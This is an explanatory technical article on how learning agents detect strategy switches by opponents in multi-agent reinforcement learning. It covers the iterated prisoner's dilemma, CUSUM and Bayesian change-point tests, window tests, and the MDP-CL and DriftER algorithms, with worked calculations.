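# Detecting opponent strategy switches in multi-agent reinforcement learning

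## What is a strategy switch, and why does it mislead a learning agent?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent's results depend on what the others do, and the others may change how they play without announcing it. A strategy switch occurs when an agent suddenly replaces its rule for choosing actions with a different one. *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of poker players, who switch as a tactic, and robot soccer teams, which switch according to the state of the match. Switches can also be unintentional. *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) mentions a person who loses interest in a task and a robot that loses an actuator. Researchers usually call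 the other agent the opponent, even when it is a partner. The agent that has to cope with it is the learner.

In basic reinforcement learning, a single agent observes the state of its environment at each step, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It looks for the policy, or strategy, that earns the most reward over the long run. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action) and a reward function. In this model, transition probabilities and rewards stay the same over time, a property called stationarity. Q-learning, a standard algorithm from 1989, relies on this property. It stores an estimate of the long-run reward of every action in every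 state and moves that estimate a little toward each new result. In a stationary environment, the estimates converge to the true values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game every round, and each player's reward depends on everyone's actions in that round. A stochastic game, or Markov game, can have several states with different payoffs, and the players' joint action influences which state comes next. A repeated game is a stochastic game with a single state.

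### How a fixed game becomes a moving target

Suppose a learner treats a stochastic game as if it were alone in it. What looks like the environment's response to its action is really a mixture of the environment's response and the opponent's choice. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Thompson Sampling for Markov Games with Piecewise Stationary Opponent Policies*, write the mixture out for two players:

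P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b T(s′ | s, a, b) · π(b | s)

Here s is the present state, s′ the next one, and a the learner's action. T is the true transition function, b runs over the opponent's possible actions, and π(b | s) is the probability that the opponent chooses b in state s. T is fixed by the game, but the learner experiences only P, which can change whenever π does. Rewards are averaged over the opponent's actions in the same way. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent's return, the total discounted reward it can expect, may therefore change when another agent updates its policy, even if the game and the first agent's policy stay the same. The proofs that single-agent algorithms converge then no longer apply.

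This is what non-stationarity means in a multi-agent setting. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from the single-agent kind, where the environment itself changes. With several agents, the game may stay the same, but the learner doesn't know the others' current policies, so situations that call for different actions look identical to it. The less the agents know about one another, the stronger the effect. An opponent that keeps to one policy, even a randomised one, doesn't cause this problem, because π is constant and so P is too. As Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out, any reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn the best reply by treating the opponent as part of the environment.

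When an opponent switches strategy and the learner's rewards fall, the learner cannot easily tell whether it tried a bad action, had bad luck, or was affected by another agent's change. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) traces the bias in such a learner's estimates to the difficulty of separating the effects of its own actions from those of other agents' evolving policies. An algorithm that combines old and new results into one running estimate adds a further problem, because for some time after a switch the estimate describes neither the old opponent nor the new one.

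### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the work on switching opponents uses the prisoner's dilemma, a small game in which two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A player gains by defecting, at the expense of joint cooperation. The two 2016 papers use the following payoffs, with the learner's payoff first in each cell.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
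|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Learner defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the opponent does, but two defectors get 1 each while two cooperators get 3 each. The iterated version repeats the round many times, so the players can reward and punish each other. The payoffs also satisfy 2 × 3 > 4 + 0, so two players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than two who cooperate steadily.

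Tit-for-Tat, which won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. Pavlov cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects if they did different things. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle* (2011) describes the same rule as "win-stay, lose-shift". The player changes its action after a payoff of 0 or 1 and repeats it after a payoff of 3 or 4. Bully always defects.

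Each of these opponents calls for a different reply over a long game. Against Tit-for-Tat, steady cooperation earns 3 a round, while alternating between the two actions averages 2 and always defecting soon earns only 1 (own arithmetic). Against Pavlov, the best reply is to play Pavlov too. Two Pavlov players cooperate, and if something disrupts their cooperation, they resume it after one round of mutual defection. If the learner always cooperated instead, Pavlov would keep defecting after the disruption. Against Bully, the learner's best reply is to defect, which earns 1 a round instead of 0.

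If the opponent switches from Tit-for-Tat to Bully halfway through 100 rounds, a fully informed learner would collect 3 points in each of the first 50 rounds and 1 in each of the last 50, for a total of 200. A learner that keeps cooperating collects 150 points in the first half and none in the second. The learner loses more when the opponent switches from Bully to Tit-for-Tat. It has settled on defecting against Bully, which earns it 1 point a round. Tit-for-Tat would return cooperation, but it copies the learner's last action, so it defects too. The learner forgoes about two points in every round after the switch (again own arithmetic), yet its rewards do not change, an effect that researchers call shadowing.

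### When does different behaviour count as a switch?

An opponent's actions can change for several reasons, and a detector that confuses them will raise false alarms or miss real switches.

In the simplest case, an agent switches suddenly between fixed strategies. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), which extends the prisoner's dilemma to multi-step games, includes an experiment like this in its Apple-Pear game. The learner's partner alternates between a cooperating and a defecting policy every 110 episodes (an episode is one complete play of the game), and the learner does not know when the switches happen.

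Drift is a gradual change in an opponent's policy. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) defines slow adaptation as change in which the distance between the opponent's policies at two successive steps always stays below some small number ε. It calls adaptation without such a bound drastic or abrupt. One of its examples of slow adaptation is an opponent that starts by choosing all its actions with equal probability and moves step by step toward a single one. No particular moment marks the change, but the small steps add up. If a partner's probability of defecting rises by one percentage point a round, it goes from certain cooperation to certain defection in 100 rounds (own arithmetic).

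A learning opponent will often drift too, since many algorithms adjust a policy in small steps, but in this case the agent's own behaviour helps cause the change. When one agent's strategy changes, so does the best strategy for the others, and their adjustments then affect the first agent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a 2018 algorithm that tries to exploit this. Each agent keeps an explicit model of its opponent and takes into account how its own actions will affect the opponent's next policy update. Lin and colleagues see two obstacles to modelling such an opponent. The data come from policies that keep changing, and every agent is modelling agents that are also modelling it.

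A fixed strategy can also change its actions in response to the other player's. If the learner defects once as an experiment after a long run of cooperation, Tit-for-Tat defects in the next round. It is still following the same rule, so it has not switched. If the learner goes back to cooperating, Tit-for-Tat does too one round later, whereas Bully would keep defecting. Pavlov looks even more erratic. Against a player that always defects, it cooperates and gets 0, changes to defection and gets 1, then changes back, and it keeps alternating this way while following the same rule.

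Whether a learner can tell such behaviour from a switch depends on what it tracks. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, only counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, so Tit-for-Tat's retaliation looks like a switch. A learner that keeps separate counts for each combination of last actions sees no change, because Tit-for-Tat still cooperates after the learner cooperates and defects after it defects, as it did before the retaliation. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov as stationary strategies because their rules depend on past actions but not on time.

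The border is not perfectly sharp, though. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a strategy called Prober, which defects early to test the other player and, if the other player keeps cooperating, plays Tit-for-Tat for the rest of the match. Prober follows one program throughout, but an observer who remembers only the last round will find two strategies separated by a change point, the moment when the distribution that generates the observations changes. In principle, one can describe any switching opponent as a single fixed rule over a long enough history, so what counts as a switch depends on how much memory the learner's model allows the opponent to have.

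### The assumption of long, steady stretches

Most detection methods make the simplifying assumption that the opponent plays one fixed strategy for an unknown number of rounds, then another, then perhaps the old one again. This is called piecewise stationarity. DiGiovanni and Tewari formalize it as a sequence of ℓ fixed policies with ℓ − 1 switch times, where the learner doesn't know the policies, the switch times, or ℓ. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) applies the same idea to single-agent problems, where the transition probabilities and rewards stay constant up to a certain step, then take other constant values until the next change. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) narrows the assumption further. It assumes that the opponent switches occasionally within a fixed set of policies, for which the learner already has responses.

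The stretches also have to be long enough to learn from. DiGiovanni and Tewari give a reason to expect this in certain games where the players are neither pure rivals nor pure partners. An advanced opponent that already knows the learner well has little need to explore. It may use its policy to "teach" the learner a way of playing that suits the opponent, and it has an incentive to change only when the learner refuses to play that way. Switching faster than the learner can follow would undermine the teaching. This seems plausible for that kind of opponent but much less so for one that profits from being unpredictable, such as the attackers in the 2017 survey who vary their behaviour to keep security guards guessing. In the experiments with alternating partners in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, detection accuracy fell when the partner changed policy quickly, because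 the learner needed several episodes to notice a change and by then the partner might have changed again.

More switches also increase the loss that no learner can avoid. DiGiovanni and Tewari measure this loss as regret, the reward an all-knowing player would have earned with the best reply in every stretch minus the learner's actual reward. In the worst case, regret over T rounds with ℓ stretches grows at least in proportion to √(ℓT), so four times as many stretches roughly double it (own arithmetic). Their definition holds the opponent's sequence of policies fixed, so it leaves out what a strategic opponent would have done had the learner played differently. It therefore doesn't count the reward lost to switches that the learner itself provokes.

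### Detecting, identifying, responding

In 2017 Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sorted the algorithms of the time into five categories by how they cope with non-stationarity, in order of increasing sophistication. The first category ignores it. For example, fictitious play can learn the right reply to an opponent that defects three times in four, but that reply becomes wrong once the opponent switches to Tit-for-Tat. The second category forgets. These algorithms give recent observations more weight or, like WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast"), learn quickly when losing and cautiously when winning. The third category responds to target opponents. It prepares for a known class, such as opponents that switch randomly among Tit-for-Tat, Pavlov and Bully, and does poorly against strategies outside that class. The fourth category learns opponent models during play, without a predefined class. This requires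 a period in which the opponent doesn't switch, but the model can be reused if the opponent returns to an old strategy. The fifth category, theory-of-mind methods, assumes that the opponent is also reasoning about the learner, and requires heavy computation.

An agent that faces a switch has to detect the change, identify the new strategy and respond well to it. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, in their 2016 paper on identifying and tracking opponents, add that the agent may never have met the new strategy, in which case it must recognise that the strategy is new and learn a reply from scratch. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that detection has to come first, because without a signal of change an agent has no clear reason to trust its past experience less. The forgetting algorithms are a partial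 counterexample. They continually discount the past without having to detect a change, but their estimates are less accurate because they draw on fewer past observations.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov both cooperate with a cooperator, so a learner that mistakes one for the other can still earn 3 a round. In experiments by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, the algorithm sometimes identified Pavlov as Tit-for-Tat and still earned the best possible reward. Detecting a switch without identifying the new strategy tends to lose more reward. MDP-CL, a 2014 algorithm, compares a recent model of the opponent with an earlier one. If the two differ too much, it discards both and plays at random until it has learned a new model, even if the opponent has only returned to a strategy it had already learned.

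## How does a change-point test decide that behaviour has changed?

A change-point test processes observations one at a time and raises an alarm when recent data fit a new distribution much better than the old one. Random data contain odd stretches even when nothing has changed, so the designer has to choose how odd a stretch must be to trigger an alarm. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces the field to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s.

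### What can a detector monitor?

A learner can usually record its own rewards, and sometimes also the opponent's actions or the transitions from one state to the next.

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva monitor rewards because these depend on the environment, the task and the agents' coordination, so a change in any of them should affect rewards. However, a fall in reward doesn't reveal its cause. Monitoring rewards also misses any switch that leaves the payoff unchanged, such as one from Tit-for-Tat to Pavlov while both players cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the four payoffs are all different, so a learner that knows its own action can work out the opponent's action from one round's reward. A detector that records only average rewards loses this information, because a learner that alternates between payoffs of 4 and 0 averages 2, and so does one that alternates between 3 and 1.

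The opponent's actions are the most direct evidence of a switch, if the learner can see them. But a detector that tracks only how often the opponent takes each action overall, as fictitious play does, can mistake Tit-for-Tat's retaliation for a switch. Keeping separate counts for each situation prevents this, but each count then has fewer observations, and a change in a rarely visited situation can go unnoticed for a long time.

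State transitions are useful when the opponent's actions are hidden, because the transition probabilities depend partly on the opponent's policy. They don't reveal a switch between two actions that lead to the same next state, and a change in the game itself can look like a change in the opponent. A repeated game has only one state, so transitions carry no information unless the learner defines the state by the players' last actions. None of these signals reveals a switch that shadowing hides completely.

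### Delay, misses and false alarms

Detection delay is the time from a change to the first alarm after it. A detector misses a change if no alarm follows it before the game or experiment ends. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva average the delay only over the runs in which the detector found the change, so a reader also needs the number of misses, because a detector that quickly finds only one change in ten still has a short average delay.

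The mean time between false alarms is how long a detector runs, on average, before it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Statisticians call it the average run length to false alarm. With a mean of 1,000 rounds, the first false alarm can still come much sooner. If false alarms come at a constant rate, the first one arrives within 100 rounds in about 10% of games and within 1,000 rounds in about 63% (own arithmetic).

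*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated data to illustrate the trade-off between delay and false alarms. The observations vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and after observation 500 their mean rises to 0.1, a shift too small to see by eye. With an alarm threshold of 2, the test detects the change 60 observations after it happens. A threshold of 1 would make the test react faster, but it causes a false alarm at observation 112.

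### The cumulative-sum test

The test in that example is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Its basic form requires the probability of each observation under both the old behaviour, f₀, and the new behaviour, f₁.

Suppose a partner cooperates with probability 0.95 in each round, independently of earlier rounds, and then switches to 0.60. A defection had probability 0.05 before the switch and has probability 0.40 after it, so it is eight times as likely under the new behaviour. A cooperative move is only 0.63 times as likely. To combine the evidence from several rounds, one could multiply these ratios. It is easier to take logarithms and add them, which gives each observation x a log-likelihood ratio:

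ℓ(x) = ln [f₁(x) / f₀(x)]

Each defection then adds ln 8 = 2.08, and each cooperation subtracts 0.46 (own arithmetic).

An older method, the Shewhart chart, applies a threshold to the latest observation alone. In this example it could only raise an alarm at every defection or at none, and the first option would give a false alarm every 20 rounds on average (own arithmetic). Page's test instead accumulates evidence by summing log-likelihood ratios over successive rounds. Xie and colleagues explain that the average log-likelihood ratio is negative before the change and positive after it, so the sum tends to fall and then to rise. With this partner, it falls on average by 0.33 a round under the old behaviour and rises by 0.56 a round under the new one (own arithmetic).

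A plain running sum would have a serious flaw. After 1,000 rounds of the old behaviour it would stand near −333, and it would need about 600 rounds of the new behaviour just to climb back to zero (own arithmetic). CUSUM therefore never lets the sum fall below zero:

W₀ = 0, Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ))

The test signals a change when W reaches a threshold h. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, W always equals the largest total of log-likelihood ratios over all possible starting points for the change, or zero if no starting point gives a positive total. The test therefore estimates the change point as it runs, although it stores only one number.

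Here is a short sequence of moves with h = 6.91 (own arithmetic).

| Round | Partner's move | Log-likelihood ratio | Running sum W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | −0.46 | 0 |
| 2 | Defects | +2.08 | 2.08 |
| 3 | Cooperates | −0.46 | 1.62 |
| 4 | Defects | +2.08 | 3.70 |
| 5 | Defects | +2.08 | 5.78 |
| 6 | Cooperates | −0.46 | 5.32 |
| 7 | Defects | +2.08 | 7.40 (alarm) |

After a single defection, five cooperative moves bring the sum back to zero. Three defections in a row raise it only to 6.24, still below the threshold, so an alarm requires at least four defections close together.

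### How fast can any test be?

*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) notes that with a threshold of h, the mean time between false alarms is at least eʰ rounds. This holds because, while the old behaviour continues, the evidence counted from any given round has a probability of at most e⁻ʰ of ever reaching h. The threshold of 6.91 is the natural logarithm of 1,000, so it guarantees an average of at least 1,000 rounds between false alarms.

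How long the sum takes to reach the threshold after a change depends on how fast it rises. Its average rise per round is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old:

D(f₁‖f₀) = Σₓ f₁(x) · ln [f₁(x) / f₀(x)]

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart. For the partner who goes from 0.95 to 0.60, it is 0.40 × 2.08 − 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.556 (own arithmetic).

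Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, used this quantity to set a limit on every possible test. He judged a test by its worst case, which is its average delay when the change comes at the least favourable moment after the least favourable history. For CUSUM, that means a change that comes while the sum is at zero. If γ is the required mean time between false alarms, the least achievable delay is approximately

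delay ≈ ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀)

and CUSUM achieves it. This is a first-order result, meaning that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as γ grows without limit. Fifteen years later, Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every value of γ, as long as the observations are independent and both distributions are known.

With 1,000 rounds between false alarms, the formula gives a delay of 6.91 / 0.556, or about 12 rounds. If the partner's cooperation falls only from 0.95 to 0.90, a defection adds just 0.69 and a cooperation subtracts 0.054. The divergence drops to 0.0207, and the delay grows to about 335 rounds (own arithmetic), which is 27 times as long for a fall in cooperation one seventh as large.

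Reducing false alarms, by contrast, adds relatively little delay. Increasing the time between them from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the delay for the larger switch, from 12 rounds to 25. The delay also depends on the direction of the switch, because the divergence is not symmetric. If the partner's cooperation rate returns from 0.60 to 0.95, the divergence is 0.333 and the delay is about 21 rounds with a thousand rounds between false alarms (own arithmetic). A return to cooperation takes longer to confirm than a drop because a cooperative move is weaker evidence than a defection.

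At an average of 1,000 rounds between false alarms, the first-order figures overestimate the delay, especially for small changes. *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* (Polunchenko, Tartakovsky and Mukhopadhyay, 2012) gives corrected formulas that account for the random path of the sum and how far it overshoots the threshold. With these formulas, the delay is about 9 rounds instead of 12 for the large change, and about 100 instead of 335 for the small one (own arithmetic). Most of the difference arises because eʰ is only a lower bound on the mean time between false alarms, so lower thresholds of about 4.9 for the large change and 2.8 for the small one are enough to average 1,000 rounds. Even so, if an opponent changes strategy every 100 rounds, a shift of five percentage points will often end before the alarm.

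CUSUM's optimality also depends on Lorden's worst-case criterion. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points of the change, whereas CUSUM takes the largest. Polunchenko and colleagues consider a detector that restarts after every false alarm and faces a change only in the distant future. In that setting, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure has the shortest average delay. The setting fits a long game in which the learner checks each alarm and carries on, but the two tests have the same delay to first order.

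### When the new behaviour is unknown

A learner rarely knows in advance how its opponent will play after a switch. It can run CUSUM with a guess, but a bad guess can hide the change. If the test is designed for cooperation falling to 0.60 and it falls only to 0.80, the sum still rises, but so slowly that the first-order delay is about 143 rounds, against 49 for a test designed for 0.80. If cooperation falls only to 0.90, the sum keeps drifting downward, as it did before the change. With these settings, the sum rises on average only when the cooperation rate is below about 0.82. If a partner's cooperation rate drifted down from 0.95 by one percentage point a round, the sum would start to rise on average only after 13 rounds (all calculations are my own).

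Generalised likelihood-ratio tests estimate the new behaviour from the data instead of requiring a guess. For every round at which the change could have started, the test finds the cooperation rate that best explains the moves since then and calculates the total log-likelihood ratio for that rate. It then takes the largest total. For a partner with two actions, each total equals the number of rounds times the divergence of the observed frequencies from the old ones. Four defections in the last 10 rounds give 10 × 0.556 = 5.6, while four spread over 20 rounds give only 2.8 (own arithmetic).

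*Quickest Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams Using the James-Stein Estimator* (2024) notes that this test matches the first-order delay of the best CUSUM for every possible new value, but has no simple recursion, so the learner has to track many possible starting rounds instead of one sum. It also needs a higher threshold for the same protection against false alarms, because it considers so many explanations that one will often fit a chance fluctuation well. In 2005 and 2008, Lorden and Pollak proposed a version that needs less computation, which evaluates each observation using an estimate of the new behaviour from earlier observations only.

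These tests still assume that the old behaviour is known. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, observes that most research sets the false-alarm frequency for one given old distribution. A learner has to estimate that distribution from play, and small errors matter. After 100 rounds, it could easily estimate a partner's cooperation rate as 0.95 when the true rate is 0.92. If it then runs a CUSUM for a fall from 0.95 to 0.90, the sum rises on average even though the partner hasn't changed (own arithmetic). *E-detectors* (2022) offers one solution. It constructs tests that guarantee a chosen mean time between false alarms across a class of old behaviours, without requiring independent observations.

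### Bayesian online change-point detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, take a different approach. Their algorithm maintains a probability for every possible run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. With each new observation, a run either grows by one or ends. The prior probability that it ends is the hazard, H. If changes come every λ rounds on average and are no more likely after a long run than after a short one, H is simply 1/λ. The recursion for the run length r and the data x is

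P(rₜ, x₁…xₜ) = Σ P(rₜ | rₜ₋₁) · P(xₜ | rₜ₋₁, data of that run) · P(rₜ₋₁, x₁…xₜ₋₁)

where the sum covers all previous run lengths rₜ₋₁. The algorithm starts with the weight that each run length had before the observation and multiplies it by the probability of the new observation, as predicted from that run's data alone. It passes a share 1 − H of the result to the run that is one step longer and moves the remaining share H to run length zero. After it has done this for every run length, it divides all the weights by their total so that they add up to 1.

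For example, suppose a partner has defected twice in 40 rounds, and the learner expects a change every 100 rounds on average. At the start of a new run, the learner considers every defection rate equally likely. The probability that the partner has just changed is 1%. If the partner now defects three times in a row, this probability rises to 7%, then 36%, then 79% (own arithmetic, ignoring any change during the first 40 rounds). Each defection shifts weight toward the short runs because defections are less likely under the long run.

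The learner can use the run-length probabilities to predict the opponent's next move. It averages the predictions of all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities, so it relies less on old data as the evidence of a change grows. To raise a yes-or-no alarm, it must also choose a cutoff, and the run-length probabilities don't directly determine how often that cutoff will produce false alarms. Each update takes more computation as the number of observations grows, but Adams and MacKay suggest dropping run lengths whose combined probability is tiny, say below 0.0001. The average computation per update then depends on the typical run length. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) applies the same recursion to a stream of rewards.

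The method assumes that observations within a run are independent draws from one distribution, and that each new run's parameters are independent of those before. It therefore treats an opponent's return to an old strategy as a switch to a new one. It also assumes, as *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) states, that given the run length, the probability of a change doesn't depend on earlier data. This assumption fits poorly when an opponent switches in response to the learner, as the "teaching" opponent does when the learner refuses to go along. After such a refusal, the true probability of a switch is much higher than the assumed hazard, so the algorithm will be slow to recognise the switch.

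### Comparing two windows

Window tests need no probability model of either behaviour. They compare a batch of recent values with a batch of older ones. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks at the proportion of values at or below each level x in the older batch, F_A(x), and in the recent batch, F_B(x), and takes the largest gap between them:

D = maxₓ |F_A(x) − F_B(x)|

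D here is a gap between proportions and is unrelated to the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The detector raises an alarm when D exceeds √(−ln α / m), where m is the number of recent values and α is the significance level, the nominal probability of an alarm in one comparison if nothing has changed. The test can detect changes that don't affect the mean, such as returns becoming more erratic.

This generality makes detection slower. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva settled on an α of 0.0002 and an m of 10, so the gap has to exceed 0.92, which means the two batches must hardly overlap. If the values are a partner's moves, D is the difference between the two defection frequencies. A fall in cooperation from 0.95 to 0.60 produces an average gap of 0.35, which exceeds the threshold only if the recent window holds about 70 rounds. For a fall to 0.90, the window would need about 3,400 (own arithmetic).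 The comparison with CUSUM's 12 and 335 rounds is loose, since α is not a mean time between false alarms, but it shows how much faster detection can be when the test is designed for a specific change.

A window test also assumes that the values in each batch are independent and that each batch is long enough to represent a single behaviour. If the opponent switches again before the recent window has filled, that batch will contain a mixture of behaviours. If the opponent drifts slowly, the older batch drifts too, and the gap between the batches may never become large.

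### When successive moves depend on each other

Independence is the assumption that a game is most likely to violate, because players in a repeated game constantly react to each other. Xie and colleagues mention a similar problem in social networks, where people's behaviour depends on their own past and on their contacts.

A partner might follow a fixed rule under which it defects in 5% of rounds overall, but with probability 0.5 after each defection. If its moves were independent, the probability that four given consecutive rounds were all defections would be 0.00000625. For this partner it is 0.00625, a thousand times higher. A streak of four or more defections begins about once every 320 rounds, and each such streak is enough to trigger the CUSUM with threshold 6.91, which was supposed to average at least 1,000 rounds between false alarms (own arithmetic). The false alarms occur because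 the detector counts each defection in a streak as independent evidence of a change, although after the first one the others were quite likely.

Dependence affects the other methods too. A generalised likelihood-ratio test can fit a high defection rate to the same streak, and the Bayesian algorithm will assign the streak to a new run. In a window test, a streak can fill much of the recent batch. Preprocessing can increase the dependence. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva smooth the returns with a moving average over eight episodes, so neighbouring values share seven of their eight returns. This may help explain why, before the shift, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised about 300 alarms on smoothed returns and almost none on raw ones.

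The usual remedy is to replace the fixed probabilities f₀ and f₁ with conditional ones, which give the probability of each move given the moves before it. For the partner above, the test would then compare a repeated defection with the 0.5 expected after a defection, so a streak would look less surprising. The recursion stays the same. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that Lai extended the lower bound on delay to dependent data in 1998, provided the average evidence per observation converges to a positive constant after the change. *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems Under Global False Alarm Probability* also uses this limiting rate in place of the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

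In a game, however, the learner's own play affects that rate. If the opponent switches from Tit-for-Tat to Bully while the learner is cooperating, every round provides strong evidence. If the learner is defecting, shadowing keeps the evidence at zero and the theory sets no limit on the delay. If the learner keeps changing its own policy, the rate may never settle. The conditional test also requires knowing how the opponent used to behave in each situation, so the learner has to build a model of the opponent before it can test whether that model still holds.

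## How can prediction errors reveal that an opponent model is out of date?

A learner builds an opponent model to predict what another agent will do next and choose a good reply. The model can be as simple as a count of the opponent's past moves in each situation, or it can be a neural network. The learner can check the model by comparing its predictions with what the opponent actually does. If the predictions start to fail more often than they should, the opponent has probably changed its strategy.

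How often a perfect model's predictions fail depends on how random the opponent is. If a partner cooperates with probability 0.95, a model that always predicts cooperation is wrong in one round out of 20. If an opponent picks its most common action 70% of the time, the best possible guess fails in 30% of rounds. A model can also be poor from the start, since the learner often has only a short stretch of play to build it from. In both cases, errors occur without any switch.

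### Relearning the model at intervals

MDP-CL ("continuous learning"), the 2014 algorithm that compares a recent model of the opponent with an earlier one, does not score single predictions. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues set out the steps in their paper on exploration. For the first w rounds, the learner plays at random and counts what happens. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state can consist of both players' last actions. The learner then estimates the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s as

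T(s, a, s′) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

where n(s, a) is the number of times it took action a in state s, and n(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that led to s′. Together with the average rewards, these estimates form a Markov decision process. The learner computes the best policy for it and starts to play that policy. Every w rounds after that, it builds a comparison model from recent play and calculates the distance between the two models. If the distance exceeds a threshold κ, the learner starts again from random play.

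The window w and the threshold κ are hard to set. A short window lets the learner compare models sooner, but with less data. With two actions per player there are eight combinations of state and action, so a learner that plays at random for 25 rounds sees each about three times (own arithmetic). The threshold must also allow for chance differences between the models. Suppose the learner observes one situation 25 times in each window. If the partner cooperates there with probability 0.95, the two estimates typically differ by about 0.06 even when the partner's strategy hasn't changed, but if it cooperates with probability 0.5, they differ by about 0.14 (own arithmetic). A threshold that suits the first partner will therefore cause frequent false alarms with the second. Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2015) similarly point out in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*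 that both parameters depend heavily on the game and the opponent, and that a player can find the best window only after the game is over.

Comparing at fixed intervals also delays detection. If the opponent switches just after a comparison, the learner waits almost w rounds for the next one. If the opponent switches halfway through a window, the comparison model mixes two strategies, and the difference may stay below the threshold until the following comparison.

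*Opponent Modeling against Non-stationary Strategies* (Hernandez-Leal, 2015) describes two extensions that reduce how much the learner must relearn after the opponent switches strategy. One gives the learner a set of opponent models in advance, so it only has to recognise which one applies. The other learns models during play and keeps them after a switch, in case the opponent returns to an old strategy.

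### DriftER's running error rate

*Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) describes DriftER, short for "Drift (based on) Error Rate", an algorithm that checks the opponent model in every round. The idea comes from research on concept drift, which occurs when the subject matter of a prediction program changes after training. The learner first explores for w rounds with R-max, a method that treats little-tried actions as if they gave the highest possible reward. It then learns a Markov decision process from these rounds, as in MDP-CL, and computes the best policy. It still makes some exploratory moves afterwards, because a switch might otherwise go undetected.

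In each later round, the learner predicts the next state, which may simply be the opponent's next action, and records whether the prediction was right or wrong. After i predictions, a share p̂ of them have been wrong. The true error rate could be higher than p̂, especially when i is small, so DriftER calculates the upper end of a 95% confidence interval with a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

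U = [p̂ + z²/(2i) + z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/i + z²/(4i²))] / (1 + z²/i), with z = 1.96

While the opponent keeps its strategy, U tends to fall toward the true error rate as data accumulate. A switch makes U rise. DriftER compares each value of U with the previous one and raises an alarm after n consecutive rises. The learner then discards the model and starts learning a new one. The designer chooses n for each game. The 2015 version required only m rises in the last n steps.

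Hernandez-Leal and colleagues tested that version in Power TAC, a simulated energy market in which trading programs bid for electricity. The opponent bid up to a price of 20 and then, at timeslot 100 of 250, raised its limit to 34. The learner could choose limits of 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35, so it could win with a limit of 25 before the switch but needed 35 afterward. Over ten games, DriftER took an average of 33.2 timeslots to detect the switch (standard deviation 13.6), compared with 85.0 for MDP-CL (standard deviation 55.0). MDP-CL used a window of 25 timeslots and the threshold that gave it the best accuracy at that window.

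DriftER detected switches faster but did not earn a higher profit, averaging 253 to MDP-CL's 261. In a noisy version of the game, where the opponent's bids varied randomly around its two limits, DriftER averaged 256 and MDP-CL 260. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which ranged from 39 to 75. DriftER did better relative to its opponent, which earned 229 against DriftER in the noisy game and 306 against MDP-CL. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the results varied widely over only ten games. The published results also don't include either algorithm's false alarm rate.

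### What DriftER's theorem guarantees

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also give a theorem, which assumes that the opponent does not switch during the learning phase and that in any later round it explores or makes a mistake with probability at most ε. If U then rises n times in a row, with n of the order of log δ / log ε, DriftER detects the opponent's switch with probability 1 − δ. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents*, describe this as a guarantee of detecting switches with high probability.

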